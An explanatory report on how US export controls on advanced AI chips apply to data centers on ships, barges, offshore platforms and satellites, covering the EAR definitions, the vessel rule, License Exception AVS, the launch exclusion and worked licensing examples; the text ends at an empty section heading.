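# How US export controls reach AI chips placed at sea or in orbit

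## What US export controls on AI chips cover

The United States restricts who outside the country may receive its most powerful AI chips. These restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS imposed special controls on AI chips in October 2022, mainly with China in mind, and has revised them several times since, most recently on 19 November 2026.

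Much of the system relies on lists of countries. If a chip is going to a country on the list for that chip, the exporter applies for a licence before shipping. These lists don't include satellites or barges carrying servers on the high seas, the ocean beyond any country's waters. Whether chips in such places are outside the controls, or became subject to them earlier on the way, depends on details of wording that seldom matter on land.

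For any transaction, an exporter has four questions to settle:

1. Is the item subject to the EAR?
2. Is there an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer?
3. Does the destination need a licence for this item?
4. Does the end user, or the end use, need one?

An item that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) falls under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but it does not necessarily need an export licence. BIS warns readers not to confuse the two in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR that defines its jurisdiction. For example, an American office chair going to Canada and an AI server going to Shanghai are both subject to the EAR, but only the server needs a licence.

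### Which chips the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled goods by code on its Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers the chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain them. An AI chip is controlled if it exceeds the performance limits in these entries, whether alone or inside a server. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of 19 November, uses the term "SI" chips for the same goods. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence".

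The main limit is a number called total processing performance, or TPP. AI chips spend most of their time on one operation, in which they multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. To find the TPP, take the largest number of these multiply-and-add steps that the chip could in theory perform each second, in trillions. Double it, because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Then multiply by the length in bits of the numbers that go into the multiplication:

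TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

If a chip has several processing units, their values add up, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

For example, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the large-server version of its H100, the chip behind many of the large AI models of 2023 and 2024. That figure assumes that half the numbers in a table are zeros, which the chip can skip. TPP excludes such shortcuts, which lowers the rate to about 989.5 trillion. The advertised rate already counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so it needs no further doubling, and the TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. At 8 bits, the H100 performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a manufacturer cannot change a chip's rating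 much by quoting its speed at a different precision.

Buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by wiring together many small chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, excluding the area of any part made with older, flat transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force since 17 November 2023, set the following limits, which combine the two measures.

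| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a | 4,800 or more | any |
| .a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| .b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 meets both thresholds in paragraph .a, with more than three times the TPP that the first requires. Manufacturers design chips close to these limits. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the limits were introduced. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold.

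Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both paragraphs if their TPP is under 4,800. Some chips and servers with encryption functions are listed under other entries, in paragraphs ending in .z, but the same performance limits apply to them. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, when it is shipped separately. When a factory or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The company has to rebut that presumption and cannot simply rely on the designer's word. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut it when the designer or its parent company is in certain countries.

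### Why chips from Taiwan fall under US law

An item can be subject to the EAR because of where it is, where it was made, what it contains or how it was made. Everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, including goods passing through. All US-origin items are also subject to the EAR wherever they are, so a chip made in Arizona remains covered in a warehouse in Dubai, on a ship in the mid-Pacific or in orbit.

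Most advanced AI chips are not made in Arizona, however. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. American design does not by itself make a chip a US-origin good. The foreign direct product rule brings these chips under the EAR by extending US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

BIS has several versions of this rule for different goods and countries. The version for AI chips, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR, has one condition about the product and another about its destination. The product must be a controlled AI chip, a server containing one, or a related item, and it must also meet one of two tests for how it was made. The first is met if the product is the direct product of specified technology or software subject to the EAR, such as controlled chip-design software. The second is met if the plant that made it, or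 any "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A tool built in Japan or the Netherlands counts if it is the direct product of the specified US technology or software. Leading chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and software, so a chip as advanced as an H100 is very hard to make without meeting the product condition.

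The destination condition hardly limits anything. An export meets it if the exporter has "knowledge" that the chip is bound for "any location worldwide", and under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. Other versions of the rule are much narrower. The supercomputer version, for instance, applies only when the machine is in China or Macau or on its way there.

That wording came in with the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme for worldwide licensing that BIS has since withdrawn. But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule when it removed most of the rest. For chips at sea, this may be the most important part that BIS kept. The earlier version depended on listed countries or on where the companies involved were headquartered. If BIS had gone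 back to it, a Taiwanese-made chip bound for the high seas might have fallen outside US jurisdiction, depending on the buyer. A point on the ocean is not a country, but it is almost certainly a location. "Worldwide" less naturally includes orbit, though a chip bound for orbit has to reach a launch site first.

The *de minimis* rule covers foreign-made products that contain American parts. Under this rule, such a product is subject to the EAR only if controlled US-origin content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value for most destinations, or more than 10 per cent for a few under the heaviest restrictions, such as Iran. Suppose a Korean company builds a $4 million equipment cabinet with $800,000 worth of controlled American parts. The share is 20 per cent, so under this rule the cabinet is subject to the EAR if it goes to Iran but not if it goes to Vietnam.

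The threshold rarely exempts AI servers. Chips account for much of a server's price, so US-origin chips alone will usually take a foreign-made server over 25 per cent, and a chip from Taiwan comes under the EAR through the direct product rule regardless of the threshold. The threshold could matter more for a foreign-built ship or satellite in which American parts are a small fraction of the value, but BIS has limited its use there too. For example, any amount of certain US-origin spacecraft parts brings a foreign-made item under the EAR if the item is going to a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster note that companies also cannot rely on the threshold under the new controls on renting out computing power.

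BIS can also act without amending these rules. It can notify a single company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR under the direct product rules, and specify which licence requirements apply to them. If a company announced a floating data center that seemed to fall outside the definitions, BIS could respond first with a notification letter.

### Exports, reexports and in-country transfers

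Under the EAR, licence requirements for physical goods apply to three kinds of event, and jurisdiction over a chip does not by itself impose any obligation.

An export is a shipment out of the United States, in any manner. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. (For technology and source code, showing them to a foreign national can also count as an export or a reexport, but this does not apply to the chips themselves.)

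These definitions leave few gaps on land, where goods that have left one country are generally in another, but they leave a gap at sea. A server shipped from Los Angeles to a barge in the Pacific is an export because it has left the United States, and the definition does not require it to arrive in a foreign country. If the same server is shipped from Singapore to the barge, it goes from a foreign country to no country. Under a literal reading, this shipment is neither a reexport, which requires two foreign countries, nor an in-country transfer, which requires the server to stay within one. BIS has a separate provision for exports to foreign vessels, so the general definitions are not the only relevant rules, but they were plainly not written with this journey in mind.

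US export rules expressly provide that launching an item into space is not an export, a reexport or a transfer. The ordinary definitions of those terms still apply to the item's journey to the launch site.

When an item passes through one or more countries on its way to a known destination, BIS treats the shipment as an export or reexport to that destination. A company that sends servers to Shenzhen through a Malaysian port has therefore exported them to China, even if the paperwork lists the port as the destination.

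### Which destinations need a licence

After establishing that there is an export, reexport or transfer, the exporter checks the country lists. BIS sorts countries into lettered and numbered groups, three of which matter for AI chips, and a country can belong to several. Country Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, such as Russia and Vietnam. D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules usually list Macau alongside China.

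Since 19 November 2026, controlled AI chips have needed a licence to go to these groups and Macau, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the five additional countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also warned countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule to expect consequences, including import restrictions and new licence requirements.

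An exclusion for American companies applies only in the five countries. A seller needs no licence to supply chips to a company that has its headquarters in the United States, or whose ultimate parent does, as long as the seller meets certain reporting requirements. Under this provision, an American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exclusion does not apply in Saudi Arabia.

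The list omits most wealthy allied countries, so a shipment to Japan, Norway or the United Kingdom needs no licence on the basis of its destination. It also omits the high seas and outer space. But ships load cargo in ports, and some of the ports best placed to fit out a floating data center are now in listed countries. Servers sent to Singapore for installation on a barge are still a shipment to Singapore, so if the buyer is not American, the question of a licence arises at the dock, before the barge leaves.

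The controls have been expanded and partly relaxed over four years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the first ones in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which applied to chips for China that combined high processing power with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections, and in October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, introduced the TPP and density limits and extended the licence requirement to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but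 that month the new administration's head of BIS told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. In June 2026 the eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was largely ignoring. Meanwhile, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, kept the licence requirement for China and Macau but replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, and so would the H100. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, restored the three country groups and added the five countries.

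That rule may also change. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which means it is already in force, but the agency is taking public comments on it until 19 January 2027.

### When the buyer or the use needs a licence

A shipment that needs no licence under the country lists can still need one because of who will receive the chips or how the recipient will use them. The best-known control of this kind is the Entity List, BIS's list of companies and other organisations that need a licence to receive specified American goods, wherever the goods are delivered.

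Two broader requirements do not depend on a list of named companies. The headquarters test requires a licence for controlled AI chips that are for any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces this test to November 2023. The remote-access rule, new in November 2026, requires a licence for chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to such companies, wherever those data centers are.

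The EAR also regulate some conduct even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. American citizens and companies need permission for certain kinds of support to weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence. This requirement still applies when they work abroad, for example when an American engineer runs servers on a ship.

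## Shipping AI chips to vessels and offshore platforms

### Data centers at sea

Engineers put servers on or under the water mainly because seawater cools them cheaply and land with enough spare electricity is scarce. Outside China, which has built data centers on the seabed, most projects are small or not yet built. Nearly all of them are in harbours or close to shore.

Microsoft ran the best-known experiment, Project Natick. In 2018 it lowered a steel cylinder containing 864 servers, which drew about 240 kilowatts, onto the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. When it raised the cylinder two years later, fewer servers had failed than in a matching group on land. Microsoft has since ended the project. In 2021 Nautilus Data Technologies opened a data center of about 7 megawatts on a barge in the port of Stockton, California. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company NYK and several partners announced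 a trial in Yokohama, with containers of servers on a floating platform beside a pier, running on solar power and batteries.

Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, another Japanese shipping company, has a much larger plan. In July 2025 it agreed with Kinetics, a company in the same group as the Turkish power-ship operator Karpowership, to convert a ship into a floating data center of 20 to 73 megawatts. They plan to begin operations in 2027. At 73 megawatts, the ship could run roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators have published little about which chips they use or plan to use. Natick used the same kind of servers as Microsoft's ordinary cloud, and Nautilus rents space to customers, who install their own equipment.

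Few companies plan to compute on the open ocean. Panthalassa, a company in Oregon, is developing steel floats that generate electricity from waves. The floats would power AI chips on board and send the results ashore by satellite. The best-known proposal to avoid regulation by putting chips at sea was fictional. In October 2023, Del Complex, a company invented by the artist Sterling Crispin, announced barges in international waters, each with more than 10,000 H100s.

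### Platforms on the US continental shelf

An offshore site near the American coast may count as part of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security includes the outer continental shelf in the definition of "United States" that applies throughout the EAR. The shelf is the seabed under American jurisdiction beyond the coastal waters that belong to the individual states. It starts three nautical miles from most coasts and extends at least 200 miles out. The Export Administration Act of 1979, an earlier basis for these controls, had the same provision.

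Suppose a company ships servers from Houston to a disused oil platform that stands on the seabed 100 miles out in the Gulf. For export control purposes, the servers have not left the United States, so there is no export, even if a Chinese company runs the platform. The headquarters test doesn't apply either, because it covers only exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which are transfers within a foreign country. The delivery is like one to a Chinese company's warehouse in Texas. The chips remain subject to the EAR, and sending them from the platform to another country would be an export from the United States.

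It is less clear whether this applies to ships and floating platforms. For its definition of the shelf, BIS refers to a statute that describes it as submerged lands, meaning the seabed and not the water above it. A platform with its legs on the seabed is on the shelf in any ordinary sense, but a ship passing overhead is not. If passing ships counted, a container ship bound for Shanghai would still be in the United States 150 miles off Oregon, and its cargo would not yet count as exported.

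The status of an anchored barge is less clear. The same statute extends American law to installations attached to the seabed, even temporarily, to develop resources. A barge that generates power from wind or waves might qualify, while one that only runs servers probably would not. But BIS adopted only the statute's description of the shelf, not this provision about installations, so the provision is weak evidence of how export controls treat a barge. A barge's operator would be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion before treating a delivery as domestic.

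### Foreign waters and the high seas

A country's territory includes the sea up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. A barge in Singapore's harbour is therefore in Singapore.

The EAR give less guidance farther out to sea. They include the American continental shelf in the United States but have no matching provision for other countries. Under the law of the sea, a coastal country has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and many other installations up to 200 miles from its shore, although foreign ships may sail freely past them. This is a good reason to treat a platform 100 miles off Malaysia as part of Malaysia for licensing purposes. In the eCFR text of June 2026, the licence requirements for AI chips cover shipments "to or within" a destination, but BIS does not define how far out to sea a destination extends. The uncertainty matters off Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which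 have many offshore platforms and where the chips have needed licences since November 2026, but it has no practical effect off Norway or Britain, where they need no licence on the basis of destination.

On the high seas there is no coastal country to consider. A shipment there from the United States is still an export, but a shipment from a foreign port meets neither the definition of a reexport nor that of an in-country transfer. BIS has one provision that may cover such shipments, a note to the vessel rule.

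### The vessel rule

The vessel rule, section 744.7 of the EAR, dates from 1996 and was not written with data centers in mind. The current text is in the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports to and for the use of certain foreign vessels or aircraft*. It applies to every item subject to the EAR, from engine parts to AI servers, and to foreign vessels under construction as well as those in service. Nobody may send such an item to a foreign vessel in port, or for its use, unless the same shipment could go without a licence, or under a licence exception, to each of the following:

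- the country where the vessel is;
- the country where the vessel is registered, or will be registered if it is still under construction;
- the country that currently controls, leases or charters the vessel, or whose nationals do.

The word "and" joins the three conditions, so the strictest of the three countries' requirements applies. Suppose a shipyard in South Korea is building a floating data center that will be registered in Panama and chartered to a Vietnamese company. Controlled AI chips need no licence for South Korea or Panama, but they need one for Vietnam, so the yard cannot receive them without a licence. Registering a ship in a country for which chips need no licence satisfies only the registration condition and does not remove a requirement that comes from the port or the charterer.

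The words "for the use of" widen the rule a little, so a supplier cannot avoid it by delivering servers to a warehouse on the quay if they are meant for installation on a ship in that port.

However, the rule has a large gap because it covers only vessels "located in any port". This wording dates back to at least the 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The restriction made sense for ships refuelling or taking on parts, which they normally do in port. A barge that receives its servers by supply boat 300 miles from land is not in port, so on the plain wording the three conditions do not apply to it. If they did, the condition about the vessel's location would have no country to refer to.

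A note below the rule covers shipments to a "launch platform or facility in international waters". BIS treats such a shipment as an export or reexport to the country or countries that own or control the platform or facility, or on whose behalf it is operated. If a data center counts as a "facility", the note closes most of the gap. A delivery from Singapore to a Norwegian company's barge would be a reexport to Norway, and a delivery to a barge operated on behalf of a Chinese company would be a reexport to China. The note does not mention the flag state, the country where a vessel is registered.

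Whether a data center counts depends on whether the word "launch" applies to "facility" as well as to "platform". On a narrow reading it applies to both, and the note covers only launch platforms and launch facilities, such as the converted oil rig from which Sea Launch sent up rockets in the Pacific between 1999 and 2014. The grammar supports this reading, since an adjective in front of two nouns usually applies to both. And if "facility" meant any facility, the note would not have needed to mention launch platforms separately. The section's history also supports the narrow reading, since its latest amendment dates from 23 October 2024, when BIS also published several changes to its rules on spacecraft.

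On a broad reading, the note covers launch platforms and any other facility. The note is part of a rule about vessels of every kind, and the second half of the sentence refers simply to "the platform or facility". This reading also fits the purpose of the controls better, since closing the gap for rocket parts but leaving it open for AI servers would make little sense.

The narrow reading is probably more natural, but relying on it would be a considerable risk for a company. BIS would have good reason to argue for the broad reading. The Supreme Court held in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that courts defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous, and this one may well be. BIS could also make a one-sentence amendment to the note so that it says "any platform or facility".

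The note also doesn't define "international waters". The US Navy uses the term for all waters beyond the 12-mile limit, including waters where a coastal country controls installations. Under that usage, a Chinese company's platform 50 miles off Norway could be both a Norwegian installation and a facility in international waters, so a careful exporter would check the requirements for both Norway and China.

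### Whether a platform counts as a vessel

The vessel rule applies only to vessels, a term the EAR's general definitions do not include. Elsewhere in federal law, a vessel is any watercraft or other artificial contrivance that people use, or could use, as transport on water. Read literally, that definition would include almost anything that floats.

The Supreme Court narrowed the definition of "vessel" in *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), which concerned a plywood house floating in a Florida marina. The house had no engine or rudder and had travelled only under tow. The Court held that it was not a vessel because a reasonable observer would not consider it designed, to any practical degree, to carry people or things over water. Lower courts generally treat mobile drilling rigs as vessels, but not platforms fixed to the seabed. They have also held that some casino boats stopped being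 vessels once their owners moored them indefinitely.

These cases concern maritime liens and injured workers, and BIS does not have to follow them when it interprets an export rule, but they give a reasonable idea of the likely arguments over what counts as a vessel. Under them, a cargo ship converted into a data center, with its engines still working, is a vessel, while an old oil platform full of servers is not. A barge that spends 15 years at one quay, with power cables and cooling pipes running to the shore, might or might not be one. Panthalassa's floats are even harder to classify because they travel across the ocean but carry only their own equipment.

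If a structure is not a vessel, the vessel rule's conditions on registration and charter do not apply. In port, the structure is still subject to the ordinary licence requirement for the country where it is located and to the controls on end users and end uses. In international waters, the note's phrase "platform or facility" fits such a structure at least as well as it fits a ship. An operator that successfully argues its barge is not a vessel therefore benefits only in port, and only if the licence requirement arose from the charterer's country or the flag state.

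### Declaring a destination in international waters

Companies that export controlled goods from the United States file an electronic declaration with the government before the goods leave. The Census Bureau sets the filing rules in its Foreign Trade Regulations. The exporter enters the country of ultimate destination, which is the country where, as far as it knows, the goods will be used, stored or processed. If BIS has issued a licence, the entry must match the country on the licence.

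A shipment to the high seas has no such country. Where the note to the vessel rule applies, the exporter can use the country that owns or controls the facility or on whose behalf someone operates it. For a barge that a Norwegian company owns and runs, the exporter would enter Norway. Similarly, when an American company sells a ship to a foreign buyer, the Census Bureau treats the new owner's country as the destination, even if the ship is registered elsewhere or is sailing to a third country.

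If the owner and the operator come from different countries, one shipment can count under the note as an export to several countries, but the declaration has room for only one. The exporter should then base its licensing decision on whichever of those countries is subject to the strictest license requirements. Declaring the flag state would be the hardest choice to defend, since neither the note nor the Census Bureau's approach to ship sales relies on it.

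Under the note, a shipment to an American-owned barge counts as an export to the United States. That description hardly makes sense, but it is harmless because no licence requirement applies to the United States as a destination.

All this applies to goods that leave from US ports. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. An exporter that ships them directly from there to a barge files no US declaration, even though the chips are subject to the EAR. The US government would have to learn of the shipment another way, such as from the seller or Taiwanese customs.

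In 2025 BIS published a list of warning signs for sales of AI chips, which the law firm Morgan Lewis summarises in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The signs include an unknown final delivery or installation address, a customer whose headquarters the seller cannot determine, and a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. BIS also advises closer scrutiny of data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips.

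An offshore project can easily set off several of these warnings for innocent reasons. A drifting float has no address, and a ship's registered owner is often a company that exists only to own that ship. A warning sign does not prohibit the sale, but a seller who ignores it may later have trouble denying that it knew where the chips were going. The seller would want to see the mooring plan, the charter contract and who owns the operator, up to the ultimate parent. The eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* also allows BIS to stop a shipment at any stage and order goods already under way returned or unloaded at a port of call.

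### License Exception AVS

Ships regularly need spare parts and supplies in foreign ports, and licensing every delivery would be impractical. The EAR therefore contain License Exception AVS, for aircraft, vessels and spacecraft, which lets exporters send certain goods without applying for a licence. The operator of a floating data center might hope to use the exception for servers.

The most promising provision is in the eCFR's *Aircraft, vessels and spacecraft (AVS)*. It covers spare parts and equipment that will stay on a ship permanently, if the ship needs them for its "proper operation". It does not apply if the ship is registered in Cuba or a D:1 country, or if one of those countries or its nationals own, control, lease or charter the ship. China is in D:1 as well as D:5, so the provision does not cover a ship under Chinese charter, even if the ship is registered in Liberia.

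AI servers are probably not necessary for the "proper operation" of a ship, even one whose only business is computing. The phrase more naturally refers to sailing, steering and staying afloat, all of which a ship can do just as well without the servers. If it also covered the owner's business on board, as an operator could argue, a floating factory could import any controlled machine without a licence by installing it on board. The argument would be much stronger for a small AI computer that helps a ship avoid collisions.

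The provision for ship's stores does not help exporters of AI chips either. It covers food, medical supplies, stores for the deck and engine crews and similar goods, in usual and reasonable quantities for the voyage out and the immediate return. Another provision covers equipment for ships registered in the United States, Australia, Canada or Britain while they are in certain foreign ports, but the equipment must be necessary for the ship's operation and the quantities must be usual and reasonable "during times of extreme need".

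Exporters cannot use AVS to ship controlled AI chips to the destinations of most concern. Section 740.2 of the EAR limits the exceptions available for chips bound for D:1, D:4 or D:5 countries, apart from some close partners, or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operate. In the eCFR text of July 2026, the permitted exceptions include ones for replacement parts and government use, but not AVS. That text predates the licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil and does not mention those countries as a group. If BIS has not changed the list of destinations, an AVS claim for chips going onto a ship in Singapore would depend on the weak argument about proper operation.

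AVS also lets ships themselves leave the United States for temporary voyages, which matters if a US shipyard installs the servers. A foreign-flagged ship may sail for any destination under its own power, but only if everything aboard that needs a licence has one. If chips would need a licence to be shipped as cargo, they still need one when installed on the ship in Texas. The owner of an American-flagged ship also may not send it abroad to sell or lease the ship or its equipment to foreigners, or change its flag while it is away. Neither provision suits a barge without engines, since it leaves under tow rather than under its own power.

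### An example with 1,000 GPUs

A Norwegian company orders 1,000 H100s for a barge on the high seas. The chips fill 125 eight-chip servers and need about 1.3 megawatts, well below the level at which BIS advises closer scrutiny. The barge is registered in Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries and is outside the three country groups to which the chip controls apply. The company has no foreign parent.

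If the servers travel from Los Angeles straight to the barge, the shipment is an export, but it needs no licence. The high seas are not on any of the country lists. If the note to the vessel rule applies, the destination is Norway, which is not listed either. The company passes the headquarters test because neither it nor any parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

If a shipyard in Busan, South Korea, installs the servers instead, the vessel rule applies in full because the barge is in port. The relevant countries are South Korea, Liberia and Norway, and the delivery doesn't need a licence for any of them. The same delivery to a shipyard in Singapore would need one, because Singapore has been on the list since November 2026 and the exclusion for American companies doesn't cover a Norwegian buyer.

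The company's customers could make a licence necessary. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule applies above a total of 12 million TPP. Each chip has 15,832 TPP, so the company could exceed the limit by renting 758 of its 1,000 chips to Chinese companies. If the exporter knew of such a plan, it would need a licence even though the barge, its flag and its operator would not otherwise require one.

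Now suppose that, before the chips ship, the Norwegian company charters the barge to a company headquartered in China. (A charter signed after delivery raises different questions.) The barge's location, Norwegian owner and Liberian flag are unchanged, but the headquarters test now requires a licence if the chips are for the Chinese company. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security worded this test to cover chips bound for "any destination" outside the three country groups, which suits the high seas better than a reference to countries would. Its example was a cloud provider headquartered in China but operating elsewhere. In May 2026 guidance, the bureau confirmed that the test applies even when the company is outside China, and the November rule left the test in place.

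In port, a Chinese charter is enough under the vessel rule to require permission for China, even if the Norwegian company owns the chips. At sea, the note would have the same effect if it covers data centers, because the barge would be operating on behalf of a Chinese company. If the note does not cover them, the exporter would have to ask who really uses the chips and whether the charter amounts to renting computing power under the remote-access rule. The Norwegian company could then argue that the chips are for itself, since it is buying them and will keep them. This argument has some force if its own crew runs the servers and the Chinese company only pays for the barge's services.

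| Where the barge receives the chips | Who runs or charters it | Licence needed? | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| High seas, from Los Angeles | Norwegian company | No | No listed country and no D:5 or Macau headquarters |
| Busan | Norwegian company | No | South Korea, Liberia and Norway all need none |
| Singapore | Norwegian company | Yes | The requirement for Singapore |
| High seas, from Los Angeles | Chinese charterer | Yes, if the chips are for the charterer | Headquarters test |
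| Busan | Chinese charterer | Yes | Vessel rule, and usually the headquarters test |

Delivery on the high seas could make the most difference if a supplier in Taiwan sends the chips directly to the Chinese-chartered barge. The headquarters test applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and a shipment from Taiwan to a place outside any country is none of these if the note covers only rocket launches. If the Chinese company takes delivery at a Taiwanese dock and carries the chips out itself, that may be an in-country transfer, because the chips have a new end user within Taiwan. If the supply boat stops in a third country to transfer the cargo to the Chinese company, the journey to that country may be a reexport. To rely on this argument, the supplier would have to hand the chips over at sea and be confident that BIS and the courts would read the note narrowly.

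The Liberian flag does not remove a licence requirement in any of these cases, but a different flag could add one. If the barge were registered in Vietnam, the Norwegian company would need a licence to install the chips in Busan, because the vessel rule would also require permission for Vietnam. For a delivery on the high seas, the flag would make no difference under the note, because the note depends on who owns, controls or benefits from the operation of the barge.

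## Launching AI chips into orbit

### What has flown and what companies plan

Satellites have carried small AI processors for years, mainly to sort pictures before sending them down, but most of these processors are too slow to count as controlled AI chips. The best-documented exception is an Nvidia H100, which can draw up to 700 watts. A SpaceX rocket put it into orbit in November 2025 on a 60-kilogram satellite belonging to Starcloud, an American start-up. Starcloud then used the chip to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare and to run one of Google's open models.

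The larger projects are still plans. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026, with Nvidia among the investors. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, sees the hard part as booking launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Its design study describes a cluster of 81 laser-linked satellites flying within a kilometre of the cluster's centre. Google would use its own chips, which are subject to the same controls as Nvidia's. The chip it tested for radiation resistance performs about 918 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 14,688.

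SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, approved its request to launch up to one million computing satellites under the name Starmind. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). On 1 December Nvidia announced a server for them. It has 72 of the new Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*). It takes up a third of the space of the land version and sheds heat through fold-out radiators (Tangermann, 2026, *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*). The land version draws well over 100 kilowatts. SpaceX plans to launch the first satellite in late 2027.

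A million such satellites would need 72 million GPUs. The FCC's deadlines call for one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). Smith also cites a list of nine companies with plans for orbital data centers. Five are American and need the FCC's approval. Only SpaceX has it so far, and that approval does not settle any question of export control.

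### The launch exclusion

Launching an AI chip into orbit is not an export under the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, last updated in January 2025, lists "Launching a spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space" first among those activities. Without this exclusion, a launch from Florida would count as an export, because the EAR define an export as a shipment out of the United States "in any manner".

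In 1982 a Texas company, Space Services, launched the first privately funded American rocket to reach space. It needed approval from several federal agencies, including an export licence from the State Department. Two years later Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act, which made the Department of Transportation mainly responsible for licensing launches and provided that a rocket or its payload does not become an export because of the launch. In 1998 Congress added that returning from space does not make something an import. Both provisions are now in section 50919(f) of the U.S. Code's title on *National and Commercial Space Programs*.

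BIS had little occasion to apply the principle to satellites until 2014, because the State Department had controlled commercial satellites since 1999 under the ITAR, its rules for military goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) brought most of them back under the EAR. In June 2016 BIS reorganised its definitions and created section 734.18, which lists the launch exclusion first. BIS excludes launches because Congress has provided by statute that a launch is not an export for the purposes of any law controlling exports. The ITAR contain a parallel exclusion, in the eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*. Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA’s Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction* (2020) argues from the same statute that, even under these stricter rules, a launch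 operator should not need the State Department's permission for the launch itself.

The BIS version is broader than the statute. It covers any "other item" as well as rockets and payloads, and it keeps a launch from counting as a reexport or transfer as well as an export. Neither text specifies a launch location, so as worded the exclusion also applies to a launch from New Zealand.

Under the statute, a payload is not an export "because of the launch", but the government can still control whatever else happens to it. Trucking a satellite to a foreign launch site or selling it to a foreign company can still be an export.

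### An American company launching from American soil

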